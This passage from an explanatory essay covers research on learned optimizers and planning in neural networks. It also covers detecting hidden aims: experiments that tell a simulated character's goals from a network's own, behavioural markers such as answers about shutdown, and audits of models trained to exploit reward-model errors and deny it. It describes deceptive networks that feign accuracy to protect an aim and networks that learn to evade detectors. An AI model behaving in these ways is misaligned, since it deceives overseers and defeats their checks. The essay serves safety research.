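A year later, an overlapping team came close to reversing that conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights as well as the activations. The network's state contains channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right. These numbers mark out a route, which the weights extend one square at a time. Obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box,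 the stronger suppresses the weaker.

After the researchers removed the weights behind this competition, both routes stayed active. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 channels that held routes cut the share of levels the network solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The researchers studied one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others.

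The researchers conclude that the network is an agentic mesa-optimizer and that the strength of a route acts as a learned estimate of its value. This estimate differs from the training reward, which penalised every step. A route's strength does not reflect its length, and the network favours short routes only because they usually reach the target first. The researchers used this fact to make the network take the longer of two paths.

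This network may be the strongest candidate so far for a learned optimizer as *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines the term. But the definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and part of this network's preference lies in how quickly routes grow. The network also provides little evidence about predictors, because it was trained with reinforcement learning to solve puzzles.

### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

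In-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, provides evidence of optimization in networks trained only to predict. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed that a transformer picks up the pattern by constructing a loss from the examples and reducing it by gradient descent during the forward pass, without changing its own weights.

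A small example shows how this could work. The prompt gives the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the model has to predict the number that goes with 4. Suppose it fits a line y = wx, starting from w = 0, with half the sum of the squared errors as its loss. One step of gradient descent of size s gives

w = s × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 15s

With s = 1/5, w is 3 and the prediction is 12. The prediction can also be written as

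s × (3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4)) = 12

After one step of gradient descent from zero weights, a linear model predicts a new answer by adding up the earlier answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. Linear attention, a simplified attention layer, computes the same kind of sum. One such layer can therefore perform a step of gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues found that training produces weights that do so.

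In their follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), they trained deeper networks on synthetic sequences. Using linear probes, they recovered the quantities that their proposed algorithm would compute, with more accuracy in later layers. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a condition on the training data, a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem. Recovering the true data distribution requires a stronger condition, so a network can have an inner optimizer that gives wrong answers.

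The evidence from ordinary language models is much weaker. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compared learning from examples in the prompt with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B and found that the two changed the model's output differently. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained models, which can't learn from a prompt, scored about as well as trained ones on the similarity measures that earlier work had used.

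Even where the account holds, the inner objective is only to fit the examples in the prompt. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that this is not agentic behaviour. A gradient step improves a single estimate and does not compare possible actions or concern anything outside the text.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

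The model therefore represented options for the last word, and its choice influenced the words before it. The experiment did not identify the criterion the model used to choose "rabbit", or show how often the model plans. Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations of this type are valid only for the prompt studied.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked for similar planning in the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. In the larger models, a feature for an upcoming word such as "accountant" caused the model to write "an" rather than "a". In tests on couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

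| Network | What training rewarded | Evidence found | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, without its search program | Predicting the results of another model's search | Future moves that affect the present one; alternative lines | The criterion |
| Sokoban networks | Winning | Routes, backtracking, competition between routes | An explicit preference for shorter routes |
| Transformers on synthetic sequences | Predicting | A step of gradient descent on the examples | Any aim beyond fitting the prompt |
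| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Predicting, then behaving as an assistant | Candidate rhymes that shape the line | The criterion, and how common this is |

### Whose planning it is

A detector that flagged any planning would flag nearly every good language model. A model that predicts poetry, for example, benefits from thinking of the rhyme before finishing the line, because poets usually do so when they write couplets. Hubinger and colleagues expect any capable language model to contain the machinery for long-term optimization, because it has to predict people who pursue long-term aims.

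The planning could belong to a simulated character (as with the poet), manage the network's own computation, or serve an aim of the network's own. Only the last would make the network the kind of learned optimizer that developers fear most, although managing computation also carries risks.

The content of a goal found in a network doesn't show whether the goal belongs to the model or to a character it is simulating. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, and the model supplied "making paperclips", the standard example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI. They consider it extremely implausible that Claude's training had rewarded this aim, and suggest that the model was drawing on stereotypical AIs from its training text. An inspector who examined the network at that moment might well find a representation of a secret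 goal, but the goal would belong to the simulated character.

Features are ambiguous because models use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for other characters. Features that activate when people in ordinary text are secretive or flattering can also change how the Assistant behaves. A persona vector can show that a model is portraying a liar, but not whether the network itself has a reason to lie.

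### An experiment to tell them apart

A better approach is to find the criterion the search uses to score options and see whether it changes with the prompt. An inspector could start with a model that predicts chess games and locate whatever scores the candidate moves. If the model is simulating the players' planning, the criterion should alternate between favoring White and favoring Black, and it should accept weaker moves when the prompt says that both players are beginners. The inspector could then give the same model a recipe, a fraudster's email and a weather report. If the same criterion scored the options in all of these, regardless of who was writing, it would be hard to attribute to a simulated character.

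The test works best on a base model. In a post-trained model, the Assistant's preferences may influence text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing, as they did in the coin-toss experiment. A constant criterion could then come from post-training. The inspector could check for this by repeating the test on the base model.

A search objective that stays the same across prompts could be an aim about the world, but it could also be to manage the network's own computation, since accurate prediction is useful under every prompt. To tell which, the inspector could change the network's internal representation of how its answer will affect readers, while keeping both possible answers equally accurate. This change might alter the answer if the network has an aim about the world, but should have no effect if it only manages its own computation.

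| Source of the planning | Criterion when the prompt changes | What the options concern | Effect of changing the predicted influence on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character | Changes with the character | The character's words and actions | Matters if the character cares about the readers' response |
| Management of computation | Stays the same | What the network computes | None |
| An aim of the network | Stays the same | The network's outputs and their results | Can change the output |

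A deceptive network could still look like the middle row, because on ordinary prompts it might choose its outputs by accuracy alone as long as it expected accuracy to protect its aim. To detect the deception, the inspector would also have to alter the network's information about whether it was in training or what would happen to it if it predicted badly. A deceptive network might then lose its reason to be accurate, while a plain predictor should continue as before.

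All this requires finding the criterion first, which took several studies even in the Sokoban network, which has only 1.29 million parameters. It may be easier to look for things that deception requires. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using transparency tools to check for long-term goals and for situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of its own place in the world. They expect situational awareness to help only slightly with predicting text, so a network might train for a long time without it, and deception would be unlikely during that time. They do expect gradient descent to produce it eventually, because it helps a model predict other AIs and how its data was collected.

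### Questions that can guide an inspection

Hubinger and colleagues also list behavioural markers of agency, which can be tested without access to the network's internals. Some concern subgoals that are useful for many aims. A tester asks what the model would do if people wanted to shut it down, whether it wants money, or what goal it would give to an AI it was building. Others concern how far ahead the model looks. For example, if a model seems to value helpfulness, a tester tells it that an unhelpful answer now will let it be much more helpful later.

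One marker is particularly relevant to predictors. The tester tells the model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The tester then repeats the question but says that people will ignore the answer. If the model favours simple experiments only in the first case, it may be choosing self-fulfilling predictions.

The answers are hard to interpret because a model may be predicting a character who wants money. A deceptive model could also give whatever answers seemed safest. Hubinger and colleagues therefore say nobody should use the markers to verify that a model isn't deceptive. The markers could help researchers decide which models, or which stages of training, to inspect internally.

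### Audits for planted objectives

Researchers can measure how well inspection works by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They taught a model about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes more highly if they contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit them. The model also learned not to admit that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it without knowing the objective.

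Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and used sparse features, searches of the data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and failed. The researchers also found that having the model write the user's side of a conversation could bring out information that the Assistant withheld, which fits the idea that the secrecy belonged largely to the Assistant character.

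Later work has tried to automate such audits. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent investigating the same kind of model found the root cause in 13 per cent of attempts. Combining the results of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 per cent. *AuditBench* (2026) tests an investigating agent on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny having it. Tools for looking inside the network sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts. Success also depended heavily on the training method. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations.

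Auditors can use these success rates to estimate how much a negative result lowers the probability that a model has a hidden aim. If that probability is 10 per cent before an audit, and the audit never raises a false alarm, then finding nothing lowers it to 2.7 per cent when the audit detects 75 per cent of such aims. The probability falls only to 6.1 per cent with a detection rate of 42 per cent, and to 8.8 per cent with a detection rate of 13 per cent.

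Even these figures are probably too optimistic for a learned optimizer that arose in pre-training. People can usually describe a planted objective in a sentence, and the training that plants it may mostly change a character the model plays. Audits for human-like traits should also work fairly well on ordinary assistants, if the persona selection model is right about them. An aim that developed without any such description might not match any of the features that auditors can interpret.

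The Sokoban research is a reason to be cautious about failed searches in general. In 2024, the researchers had access to every weight of a very small network and good reason to expect planning, but their probes missed what they later identified as a form of value estimate. They appropriately described their confidence as low. A similar failure in a model a hundred thousand times larger would be much weaker evidence that nothing was there.

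Developers also have to be careful about training a network until a detector stops responding, because this may remove the search or merely teach the network to represent it in a way that the detector misses. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer tools that remain reliable under such training, but think tools for inspecting a finished model or monitoring it during training might be enough if predictors mostly turn out well by default.

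### Replacing the criterion

If inspectors did find a search, developers might be able to redirect it. John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He assumes that a capable network may learn a general-purpose search that takes its target as an input, expressed in the network's own concepts. Developers would use interpretability tools to find where the target enters and insert a concept such as the user's intent. They would not need to define that concept, because the network would already have learned it.

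The Sokoban experiments show that changing a network's plan is easier than changing the criterion it uses to choose plans. Bush and colleagues could make their network take a longer route, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they stopped intervening, their network usually made a better plan and followed that instead. The original criterion remained, and replacing it would be difficult because the network's preferences are spread across the weights that extend routes, erase them and break ties, so there is no single place to write a new target.

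A predictor of people may be a better candidate, since it needs a search that can work toward the aims of whichever person it is predicting. But developers who fixed that search on one target would turn a pure predictor into an agent, and its safety would depend on whether they had chosen the right internal concept. A network could easily have separate concepts for what users intend, say and would approve of, and the three might coincide on every example the developers checked. Other searches in the network might also keep their original criteria, and learned habits might override the modified search, as in the forgotten chess puzzles.

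Hubinger and colleagues are more interested in editing what a predictor represents about the world. With sufficiently powerful tools, a user could condition directly on there being no other AIs, instead of supplying news reports that imply it. The model's prediction would then not have to account for improbable reports, and the technical report from the opening example could come from a world without AI authors. Current methods make much smaller edits, such as changing a box's planned route or the last word of a couplet, whereas the absence of AI would affect almost everything a model represents about the modern world.
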